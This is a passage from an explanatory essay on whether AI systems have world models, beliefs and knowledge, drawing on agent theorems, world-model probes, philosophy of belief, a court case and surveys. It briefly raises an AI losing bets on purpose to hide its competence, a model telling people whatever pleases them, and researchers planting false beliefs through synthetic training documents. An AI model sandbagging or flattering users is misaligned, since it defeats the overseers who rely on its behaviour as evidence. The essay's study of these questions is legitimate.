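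Deep goals can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.99 need only succeed a hundredth as often as the best policy, but if it does so for goals up to depth 20,001, the bound for P = 0.5 is again 0.05.

### Agents that look one step ahead

When n is 1, the bound does not limit the error. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof or a fact about short-sighted agents, Richens and colleagues considered an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state and has no competence beyond that. They proved that its policy does not limit any transition probability.

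The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. If the valve is equally likely to be shut at the next step whatever the controller does, every choice is optimal, and the controller's policy fits a probability of 0.1 as well as one of 0.9. A short-sighted agent's choices can still show how actions compare. If it orders the valve to shut when asked to have it shut at the next step, that order must be at least as likely to work as any other action, but the operator can't tell whether it works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

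### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their algorithm, in which the agent bets on unbroken runs. If the valve sticks 30 per cent of the time, an optimal controller will prefer a bet that it obeys three times in a row (34 per cent) to a bet that it sticks once, but will prefer the bet that it sticks once to a bet that it obeys four times in a row (24 per cent). The operator can infer from these two choices alone that the valve sticks between about 28 and 32 per cent of the time, and longer runs narrow the range.

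The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned about it from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the probabilities the algorithm recovered.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
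|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The error fell as the agents gained experience, but increasing the goal depth beyond about 100 made little difference. The remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps give about 100 observations of each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

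Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The algorithm still worked, using only the agents' choices, because their average failure rate was low. But these agents explicitly stored a model of the environment and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an agent that has one. Only the theorem supports the claim that a model can also be recovered from agents whose designers never gave them one.

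### The assumptions, and what Cifuentes relaxes

The theorem makes four main assumptions.

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and they never change.
- The agent can observe the state of the environment fully.
- The agent's policy is deterministic.
- The observer can set goals for the agent, in terms of the environment's states and the agent's actions.

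A real waterworks violates the first assumption, because valves wear out and a burst tank does not repair itself. The two-state controller from the previous section does not satisfy the last assumption, because it has a single built-in aim and nobody can offer it a bet.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes the second and third assumptions and keeps the other two. If a controller chooses its lamp at random, the operator has to find out which lamp it is more likely to light, which may take repeated questions. The failure rate must also be below one half. A controller that tossed a fair coin to choose the lamp would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but the operator could learn nothing about the valve from its choices.

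The error still shrinks in proportion to the square root of the depth, but the guarantee is weaker. The table compares the two bounds for goals of depth 201.

| P | Failure rate | Bound for deterministic agents | Bound that also covers random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.065 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.071 | none |

Removing the assumption of full observation does not reduce accuracy any further. This is surprising, because the theorem then covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. The result holds because the test goals have no deadline. After lighting its lamp, a blind controller can send orders at random and will eventually have ordered an open valve to shut 100 times, so it needs to know how reliable the valve is but not whether it is open.

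The result also requires the observer to state the goals in terms of the real states, so that the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that could see nothing would not need to know the transition probabilities. The result might also be false if the agent were penalised for taking a long time.

A separate theorem, for deterministic agents that see the whole state, needs only bets on unbroken runs. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the depth, much faster than under the original general bound, and the agent has to be good at far fewer goals. The failure rate must again be below one half.

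### Networks that predict without a map

The theorem assumes competence at many goals. A sequence model, a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, may be good at only one task, so researchers have to test whether it has recovered the structure behind its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases such tests on behavioural equivalence.

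Earlier tests checked whether a network's predicted next move was legal. The 2024 paper uses a game to show that a high score on such a test can be little evidence that a network tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, though it has no information about the board. Vafa and his co-authors therefore examined longer continuations in two ways.

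- The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both.
- The *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the real differences between their continuations that the network detects, and its precision is the share of the differences the network draws that are real.

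Three networks were trained on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. For all three, nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
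|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced one per cent of its turns with random legal ones, only 69 per cent of its journeys were valid. When they replaced ten per cent, only 8 per cent were. The network trained on random walks still produced valid journeys 97 per cent of the time when they replaced half its turns. Even so, the street map they reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets. A map reconstructed from correct directions, with random errors added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

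To know which intersection it has reached, in the possible-history sense, a network must be in different states at different intersections, and the distinction test checks for this. The compression test compares two routes to the same intersection. Treating them differently shows only that the network has kept some information about the route. But if it allows a continuation after one route and not after the other, it must be wrong about the streets at least once. The test is strict, because one such disagreement among thirty sampled continuations counts as a failure. The random-walk network could therefore have mostly known where it was, despite its score of 0.50.

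The same tests distinguished between two networks that played the board game Othello. Both did well on the earlier tests, but the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and the one trained on championship games scored zero. Language models of the time also did badly. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about three people in three seats, but scored only 0.21 for compression when different clues left the same arrangements open. The highest compression score in the published results is 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), although the accompanying text says that no model exceeded 0.40.

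These failures don't contradict the theorem about agents. Reaching a single destination is a goal of depth one, for which the theorem guarantees nothing.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a network learns something new, rather than what it predicts. Its inductive-bias probe briefly trains the network further on a small artificial task in which the right answer depends only on the true state. In Othello, for example, the researchers give each board position a random label of 0 or 1. They repeat this with many sets of labels and look at the network's answers for games outside the training set. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and its answers for different positions should often differ.

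A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the researchers trained networks to write out the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. The networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. This grouping is coarser than behavioural equivalence, because two such boards can allow different moves later in the game.

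In the best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that summarised its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. A simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the law every time.

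The task itself may explain part of the difficulty. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the planet's positions give little information about the size of the force on it. But they do show how the force changes with distance, and three of the five formulas did not include distance. The probe is good evidence that the network did not readily apply Newtonian mechanics to a new task, but weaker evidence that it lacked the relevant information, since a network can contain information that it still cannot use after a small amount of further training.

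### From a model to knowledge

Richens and colleagues claim only that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no "deeper epistemological claims" about what it knows. A sceptic can go further and object that the extraction algorithm creates the model rather than finding it in the policy. Suppose the valve controller contains no estimate of P, just a table with "red" for every k up to 69 and "green" from 70 onwards. The operator's algorithm turns this table into the number 0.7. A sufficiently clever procedure might also extract a football result from the rock discussed earlier.

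Unlike the rock, the controller acts on the information, and it wins its bets because its switch is in the right place. The algorithm is also the same for every agent and environment the theorem covers, and its only input is the agent's choices. Anything it reveals about the valve must therefore come from the controller or from the assumption that the controller is competent.

The result depends mostly on that assumption, as one can see by applying the definition of possible-history knowledge. Suppose the possible histories include valves of every degree of reliability, and the controller is competent in all of them, perhaps because its engineers always train it until it is. Whenever it lights the green lamp, "at most k" must be at least 1 − δ times as likely as "more than k". By Moses's principle about necessary conditions, the controller knows this when it lights the lamp. Together, its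 bets confine P to the same narrow range in every history compatible with its state, so it knows that P lies in that range.

Suppose a factory sets the switch to 70 in every controller it makes, and sends them to waterworks with all kinds of valves. One happens to be installed on a valve that obeys 70 per cent of the time. It makes the same choices as a trained controller, and the algorithm returns the correct probability. But its switch would also have been set to 70 if the valve had obeyed half the time, so it does not know how reliable its valve is. The two controllers are competent for different reasons, and nobody can tell those reasons from their policies.

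The operator may also find it hard to establish that the controller is competent. She could let it carry out its bets and count how many it wins, but she could use the same trials to count how often the valve responded as commanded, and then she would not need the controller. The algorithm is more useful when she has other grounds for trusting the controller's competence, or when trials would be dangerous. The theorem does not apply if the controller might be losing bets on purpose, as Flint feared an AI could.

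The same questions reveal an agent's beliefs under a weaker assumption. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, the algorithm recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. A controller that assumed the valve obeys 90 per cent of the time would switch at 90. The previous section described three controllers that behaved alike because differences in how much they cared about floods cancelled out differences in their confidence. Bets with a goal set by the operator would distinguish them, provided that they really pursue it. The operator would still have to test the valve to find out which controller's belief about it was accurate.

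Richens and his co-authors also answer the sceptic that an agent with an accurate world model can in principle work out a good policy for any goal, including those it has never met. A list of answers could hardly make an agent competent at every goal of depth 201, because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But the proof uses only a small selection of these goals. For one valve it needs about a hundred bets, and an agent can win them all with a single stored number. A controller could store such a number for every transition in the waterworks and still be unable to combine them into a plan, much as a poor chess player can know the rules and the position without knowing who wins. To show that it can use the numbers, the controller has to succeed at goals that require combining them.

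An agent that fails at those goals may still have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its choices may then be wrong, and the algorithm may underestimate what the agent has learned.

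## Whether knowing takes more than behaving as a knower would

Even if the valve controller wins its bets, plans well, and answers every question about the tank correctly, a sceptic may still say that it only behaves as if it knew. The operator could reply as follows.

1. To believe something is to have the dispositions of someone who believes it.
2. To know something is to believe it when it is true, provided that the belief is not true merely by luck.
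3. An observer can test from outside whether a system has the dispositions, whether the belief is true, and whether it is true by luck.

If these premises are right, she can test the controller's behaviour and check the tank to settle whether the controller knows that the tank is full.

The conclusion is false if knowledge means possible-history knowledge, since the two parity boxes behave identically but do not know the same things. A defender of the argument would reply that knowledge requires belief, and that the box that stores every bit has no belief about the third bit because the bit makes no difference to anything the box would do. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on what belief is.

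### Belief on the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something depends entirely on "superficial" facts, meaning facts that are fairly easy to observe. Behaviourists hold that the relevant facts are what a being does and would do, including what it would say. Interpretationists, such as Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson, hold that a being believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour and surroundings ascribes to it. On both views, if a solid lump of balsa wood always behaved exactly like someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous, it would think so too. Balsa wood presumably cannot behave like that, but both views are meant to cover every conceivable case.

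Schwitzgebel's own version also counts dispositions to draw inferences and to have conscious experiences. It leaves out brain states and the details of how a mind works. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she enjoys parties, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was in their head.

He also argues from our reasons for wanting the word "believe". Suppose we found that our friend Jordan had all the dispositions of a believer but a completely different internal structure, and we decided that Jordan merely "schmelieves" things. We would soon want another word for what Jordan shares with everyone else, because we use that to predict things like which birthday presents people would like. We would also apply the new word to new acquaintances, whose internal structure we had not examined. In practice, we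 would use it as we now use "believe".

Some philosophers reply that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying structure. Schwitzgebel answers that this would yield a science of human or mammalian belief, and would rule out aliens and machines before anyone had examined them. He is probably right about what we want from the word "belief" in everyday life. But we can predict our friends from a few observations partly because they are built like us. The waterworks operator cannot assume that a sealed controller is built like her. Even if she agrees that believing consists in dispositions, she has a practical reason to care about the controller's structure, because it would help her work out what the controller would do in conditions she has not tested.

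### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known objection to the premise about dispositions is based on a machine that Block described in 1981 to defend a view he called psychologism. On this view, two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour but differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

Block's machine has to pass a Turing test of fixed length, say one hour. Its programmers first list every typed conversation that could fit into an hour, then keep only those in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a message, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with that message, picks one, and sends the next line. It does the same after each later message, matching the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, but the machine only matches strings of characters. Block concluded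 that the intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers.

We can adapt the case to belief. Imagine a controller that looks up its replies and valve commands in a table with an entry for every possible sequence of questions and float signals. It reports that the tank is full exactly when an ordinary controller would. A behaviourist has to credit both controllers with the same beliefs, but someone who shares Block's intuition will say that the table believes nothing.

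Oddly, on the account in terms of histories, the table controller knows as much as any machine with its inputs can, because it has to keep a record of everything it has received to find its place in the table. If it lacks something that a knower has, that something isn't information.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. If the judge could send any of 100 messages at each of 50 turns, the programmers would need 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a table for the simple controller in an earlier section, which received one of three float signals every minute, would need more than 10²⁸ entries to cover an hour, although the rule the controller follows needs only two states.

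Block answered that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because a definition of intelligence should hold in every conceivable case. This is a fair answer to someone who defines intelligence or belief as a set of dispositions. It matters less to someone who uses behaviour as evidence, since the machines she observes are limited in size. If a small device gives good answers to a huge variety of questions, it cannot be looking them all up, so it must produce them in some way that needs less storage.

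Another reply is that the table fails outside the cases it covers. It runs out of responses after an hour, while a person could go on talking. The programmers could extend it to cover two hours or two hundred years, but any finite table has a limit. People also have limits, and it would be strange if a machine that could outlast any human conversation lacked beliefs because its responses would eventually run out. The table also has no responses about events its programmers did not foresee. Block reasonably thought that a system could be intelligent without knowing the news, but a machine that has to know whether a tank is full this evening needs up-to-date inputs, and its table must have an entry for each of them.

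Incomplete lookup tables are common in practice because neural networks can memorise their training examples. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe a network that learned addition on a clock face, where ten plus five makes three. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on new sums too, and researchers who examined the network found that it had acquired a general method and then discarded the memorised answers. An observer could have noticed the change by testing the network on new sums, without examining its internals. A complete lookup table would also pass this test, but nobody will ever encounter one for a complex task.

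### Reciting, and storing answers one by one

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He argues that because its programmers supplied its answers in advance, the machine is like a man who does not speak for himself but courts a woman with love poetry that a friend whispers to him.

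An observer who hears only the words can't tell reciting from speaking. In a later chapter, included in the readings for edX's online philosophy course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block made the related point that our ordinary descriptions of behaviour already refer to the mind. The same arm movements might be throwing, or part of a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause. If "behaviour" includes the difference between reciting and answering, Ben-Yami may be right that behaviour settles the matter, but the operator can't observe that difference from outside. If "behaviour" means only the characters on the screen, she can observe it, but the table and the person behave alike.

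On one theory of knowledge, it also matters directly whether a system stores its answers one by one. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned the twenty words and combines them. Both understand all hundred sentences. Martin Davies, who developed the idea, held that only the second speaker has tacit knowledge of what each name means, because a single state explains her grasp of all ten sentences that contain it. A table of replies is like the first speaker because it stores each answer separately.

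Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire it, because certain features of their architecture satisfy Davies's conditions. One of these conditions, which Budding calls causal systematicity, requires a common cause.

Tacit knowledge depends on internal structure, but behaviour is still relevant to it. Suppose two speakers understand the same sentences, each made of a name and one of ten predicates. The first has memorised the meaning of every sentence separately, while the second works it out from the parts. If both are told what one new name means, only the second can immediately understand ten new sentences. If her memory of a name were damaged, she would also lose ten sentences at once. An observer who can teach or damage a system may therefore be able to distinguish designs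 that give identical answers when left alone.

### Representations and dispositions to act

For anyone who thinks that believing takes both internal representations and dispositions to act, the two need separate evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have proposed for a state to represent something:

- It carries information about what it represents.
- It influences what the system does.
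- The system reasons with it in ways that resemble ordinary human reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It arose through a process of selection, such as evolution.

They argue that language models satisfy all five, with training as the process of selection, though they also mention negative results. Most of their evidence comes from inside the networks.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have the right dispositions to act. On the interpretationist view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A system with no actions would therefore have neither. They don't think this excludes a model that produces only text, since a person who could act only by typing messages could surely have beliefs. They also point to software agents built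 on language models, which divide a programming task into steps, write and test code, and change the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes a certain file contains the error and wants to fix it. But the goals come from the user's instructions, and an agent without lasting memory carries nothing over from one session to the next.

They consider instability the most serious threat. If slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to find one set of beliefs and goals that explains all its outputs. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and goals. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and so tells different people different things.

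Both answers limit what an observer can learn from a model's behaviour. If every conversation creates a new agent, the observer learns much less from one conversation about what the model will believe in the next. If the model says whatever pleases people, its statements are poor evidence of its beliefs. An observer who explains inconsistencies as lying also needs independent evidence that the model has the goal of pleasing people, because otherwise she could reconcile any inconsistency with any belief.

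Another objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a mental state is a belief only if its holder could revise it in response to strong evidence against it. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it might seem to have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still respond to corrections and examples within a conversation. Helton's argument would show at most that information stored in the weights is not a belief until the model uses it in a conversation.

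### The demand for conscious experience

If beliefs include dispositions to have experiences, as Schwitzgebel thinks, an observer can't establish them from behaviour alone. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous avoids buying them and feels revolted when she sees them. If another person said and did the same things but felt delight, we would hesitate to say that he found them hideous. Schwitzgebel concludes that a being without any experiences would be a borderline believer at best. He also expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any machine is conscious, because every test for consciousness relies on assumptions that some experts reject.

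*Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that the traditional analysis of knowledge does not require consciousness. A critic who wants to add experience to truth, belief and justification needs a reason. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that a machine has beliefs but denies that it can know anything. It does not answer Schwitzgebel, who places the experience requirement on belief itself. Pointing out that people keep their beliefs while they sleep does not answer him either, because a person in dreamless sleep is still disposed to have the relevant experiences when she wakes up, and an unconscious machine is not.

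Schwitzgebel suggests a way to avoid the dispute. He defines belief\* as belief without any commitment to conscious experience. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when relevant, rarely denies it or claims ignorance, draws the obvious conclusions, and keeps doing this unless it gets contrary evidence. In his view, the chatbots of early 2025 met these conditions for widely known facts like this one, but were too erratic to have beliefs\* about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

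A robot's actions can be evidence as well as its words. Suppose a robot in a nursing home has learned that a patient's pills are in the second drawer, and somebody moves them while it is away. At pill time it goes to the second drawer, having told a colleague that the pills are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether anyone has moved them. We can explain all this by saying that it believed\* the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects that people will soon forget to pronounce the asterisk and the meaning of "believe" will change.

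If we replace belief with belief\* throughout the operator's argument, the premise about dispositions becomes true by definition. The change matters little to her, because she wants to know whether the controller will keep tracking the water and acting sensibly while she is at home. Someone who wants to know whether the controller has a mental life would learn nothing from the revised argument.

### True by luck

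In 1963, Edmund Gettier published two examples in which someone has a justified true belief that hardly anyone would call knowledge. A similar case can arise with a machine. A controller uses a float to tell whether a tank is full, and the float has worked perfectly for ten years. At noon the float jams in the high position, and by mid-afternoon the tank is half empty. A maintenance crew testing a hose then happens to refill it. When the operator asks that evening, the controller reports that the tank is full, and it is. The controller has relied on an instrument with an excellent record, but its report is correct only because the crew refilled the tank.

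Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge explains what has gone wrong. According to Nozick, someone knows p if four conditions hold:

- p is true.
- She believes p.
- If p were false, she would not believe p.
- If circumstances were slightly different but p were still true, she would still believe p.

The last two conditions require her belief to track the truth. The controller fails the third, because it would have given the same answer if the crew had not come. The operator could discover this from outside by draining some water and asking again, so this case supports the premise about testing for luck.

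The third condition depends only on what would most easily have happened if p had been false, whereas possible-history knowledge depends on every history the observer admits, however far-fetched. Suppose the float is working normally and a jam is possible but very unlikely. The controller reports that the tank is full and would also report, if queried, that it is not the case that the tank is empty and the float jammed. Both statements are true.

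| What the controller says | Does it track the truth? | Possible-history knowledge, if jams are admitted | Possible-history knowledge, if jams are excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is full | yes | no | yes |
| The tank is not empty with a jammed float | no | no | yes |

If the tank were not full, the most likely reason would be that people had used the water. The float would then have dropped, and the controller would have reported that the tank was not full. The controller therefore tracks whether the tank is full. But if the tank were empty with a jammed float, the controller would still report that it was not, so it does not track whether this second statement is true.

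Nozick's theory implies that the controller can know that the tank is full without knowing something that obviously follows from it. Many philosophers regard this as a serious defect. Nozick accepted this result because it lets people know ordinary facts without knowing that no elaborate deception is taking place. On the histories account, the controller knows both facts or neither, depending on whether the observer allows for jams.

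Nozick's fourth condition has no counterpart in possible-history knowledge. A faulty controller might detect a full tank only on some evenings but never register a partly filled tank as full. When it does detect a full tank, it has possible-history knowledge that the tank is full, but it does not know this by Nozick's standard, because it could easily have missed it.

Nozick also had to account for how people arrive at their beliefs. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would hide it and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet she plainly knows he is well when she sees him, so Nozick asked only what she would believe if she used the same method she actually used.

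The same problem can arise with a controller that, as a precaution, assumes the tank is full whenever the cable from the float goes dead. The tank is most likely to empty through a burst that would also cut the cable, so if the tank were not full, the controller would still report that it was. This evening, however, the controller is reading a working float, and by Nozick's revised condition it can know that the tank is full. To apply that condition, the operator has to find out that the controller has two ways of reaching the same answer. She might discover this by cutting the cable herself, but she needs some idea of how the controller works to decide which trials involve the same method.

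A machine's past can matter too. The controller in the previous section whose switch was set to 70 at the factory was right about its valve by coincidence, but it made the same choices as a trained controller. The operator could learn of the coincidence from the factory's records without opening the casing. So the claim that she can test for luck from outside is more plausible if "outside" includes the machine's history and surroundings as well as its behaviour.

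### Criteria for artificial agents

Lawyers need a way to attribute knowledge before philosophers agree on what belief is. A company's liability may depend on what it knew, and some of its information may have passed only through its software. Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, offered a pragmatic analysis of when an artificial agent knows something and when its principal, the person or company it acts for, also counts as knowing it.

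Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, gives four conditions from their later book on the subject. An artificial agent knows p if and only if:

- p is true;
- the agent has ready access to the information that p;
- it can use the information to fulfil its function;
- it gained access to the information through a reliable cognitive process.

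The conditions don't mention belief or consciousness. They draw on an example by the philosopher Andy Clark, in which a passer-by asks whether you know the time, and you say "yes" while reaching for your phone. You count as knowing because the information is easy to reach and use. Amazon's website knows a customer's address in this sense if the address is correct, the site can retrieve it without an impossibly long computation and use it to deliver books, and the software that recorded it was reasonably free of bugs.

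The ready access requirement excludes the spy described earlier, who would need a million years to decode a message, and the usefulness requirement excludes the rock. Chopra notes that access can be more or less ready, so the standard for knowledge can vary. The reliability requirement excludes success by luck. If a bug happened to put the correct address in the database, the books would still arrive, but the website would not know where to send them. Someone who looked only at deliveries to that customer would see nothing wrong. To find the problem, she would have to enter other addresses or read the code.

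Singapore's Court of Appeal faced the question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off the supply of normal prices. B2C2's trading program responded with a fallback price that its programmer had set, and sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, as part of its defence, that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it, but no one at B2C2 had been aware of the trades as they happened.

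The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, because the program was deterministic and did only what he had written. They found that he had not known anyone would trade under such a mistake, and B2C2 won. By Chopra's criteria, the program may have known that normal prices were missing, since it detected this and acted on it. But nothing suggests it had any information about what the buyers believed, so considering the program's own knowledge would probably not have helped Quoine. The court's approach would be harder to apply to a language model, because its developers do not write its answers.

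### Five definitions and a survey

Some philosophers think that a true belief can be free from luck and still fall short of knowledge. Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp doesn't know why he has these beliefs and has never checked them. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature, because he has no reason to trust his beliefs. Others reply that reliability is enough for knowledge. A float-operated controller is in much the same position as Truetemp, so this disagreement applies to most simple machines.

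In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. They then asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with each definition on a five-point scale. In the table, "agreed" means a score of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means a score of 1 or 2.

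| Knowledge is ... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that nobody can analyse into belief and other parts | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| true belief that arises from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

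The two definitions with the broadest support, justification and virtue, are also the hardest to test by behaviour. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to its sources in the training data, or examining the network to see whether it recalled the answer or guessed. A model can also explain its answer step by step, but they warn that someone has to verify the steps before the explanation counts as a justification. True belief and successful prediction are easier to test from outside, but most philosophers in the survey rejected successful prediction as a definition.

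An example from Fierro and colleagues shows how much the definition of knowledge matters. They asked the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open language model, about platypuses. It said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Their true-belief test requires a model to believe everything that follows from a belief and nothing that contradicts it, so by that test they concluded that Llama 3 did not know that platypuses are mammals. It passed their test for justified true belief because it gave a sound explanation, and their test for useful prediction because it is nearly always right to assume that a mammal does not lay eggs.

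The strict test is too demanding, because no one believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and by this standard people would know nothing either. It is also doubtful that Llama 3's answers contradict each other. Someone who says that mammals don't lay eggs may mean only that they typically don't, and can consistently add that the platypus does. A few more questions might have shown whether Llama 3's answers were about typical mammals or all mammals.

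In 2024, Fierro and colleagues asked roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists whether language models know anything at present. Among the philosophers, 11 per cent said yes and 54 per cent said no. Among the computer scientists, 34 per cent said yes and 31 per cent said no. More people in both groups thought that such models could know things in theory (24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists). The samples were small, so these figures are only a rough guide to opinion at the time.

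The respondents were also divided about whether knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans. Among the philosophers, 33 per cent thought it should and 30 per cent thought it should not, while the computer scientists favoured a different definition by 44 per cent to 34. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a separate concept of knowledge for language models. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026) considers what other kind of knowledge a model might have if it lacks justified true belief. Anyone who introduces such a concept has to decide which of the old conditions to keep. If it required only truth, ready access and usefulness, the controller with the jammed float would count as knowing that the tank was full. An operator who trusted it for that reason could go home, and nothing would stop the tank from running dry overnight.

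## What a language model's answers and actions show about what it knows

The float gives the waterworks controller new information about its tank every minute, but a language model has no such link with France. Whatever it has picked up about France came from text, mostly during training, which stored the results in its weights. An observer who asks whether the model knows that Paris is the capital of France therefore has to decide which texts it could have been trained on, as well as which capitals France could have had.

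### Choosing the histories for a trained network

Suppose the observer treats geography as fixed and considers only histories in which Paris is the capital of France. The model then knows, in the possible-history sense, that Paris is the capital, because this is true at every point in those histories. But every machine automatically knows it in this sense, much as it would know a theorem, including a float switch and a network with random weights that has never processed any text.

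An analyst has to consider possible histories in which France has a different capital. If she changes only the capital, one of these histories will have the French government in Lyon while every encyclopedia and newspaper still gives Paris as the capital. Training on the same text, from the same random starting weights, would produce the same model. The model's state would then be compatible with either capital, so it would not know which one France has.

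It makes more sense to let the training text vary with the world. If France were governed from Lyon, most writers would say so, and training on their text would produce different weights. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (Broersen, 2025) makes a similar point, that chatbots would have said different things if the facts had been different. The table shows how much depends on the observer's choice.

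| Histories the observer admits | Could the same weights occur with another capital? | Does the model know that Paris is the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is always Paris | no | yes, and so does every other machine |
| The capital varies, but the text does not | yes | no |
| The capital varies, and the text reports it correctly | only by coincidence | yes, if the observer excludes the coincidence |
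| The capital varies, and a worldwide forgery is possible | yes | no |

The date of the training text also matters. If France moved its capital the day after the developers finished collecting text, the model's weights would be the same as if it hadn't moved. An observer who takes this history into account can say that the model knows what the capital was when people wrote the text, but not what it is today, unless someone has since given the model current information.

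Another difficulty is that weights are extremely detailed. A large model has billions of them, and changing one sentence in the training text would usually alter some of them slightly. If the local state includes every digit of every weight, the model "knows" what was written on an obscure page even when that page has no noticeable effect on its answers. The same problem arises with the rock whose electrons record last night's football match. Behavioural equivalence is a coarser test. The observer can count the training text as part of the model's input history and ask whether the model would have answered any later question differently if the text had read "Lyon".

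Nobody can rewrite everything people have written about France and retrain a large model, but a smaller version of this experiment is possible. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes how researchers write documents about an imaginary world in which some fact is different, train a model further on them, and then question it. The model sometimes adopts the invented fact, though less often if the fact is implausible. When it does, its answers clearly depend on the text rather than on the world, since the text is false. An observer who credits a model with knowledge of France also needs some reason to think that the people who wrote its training text were well informed.

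### The same question in other words

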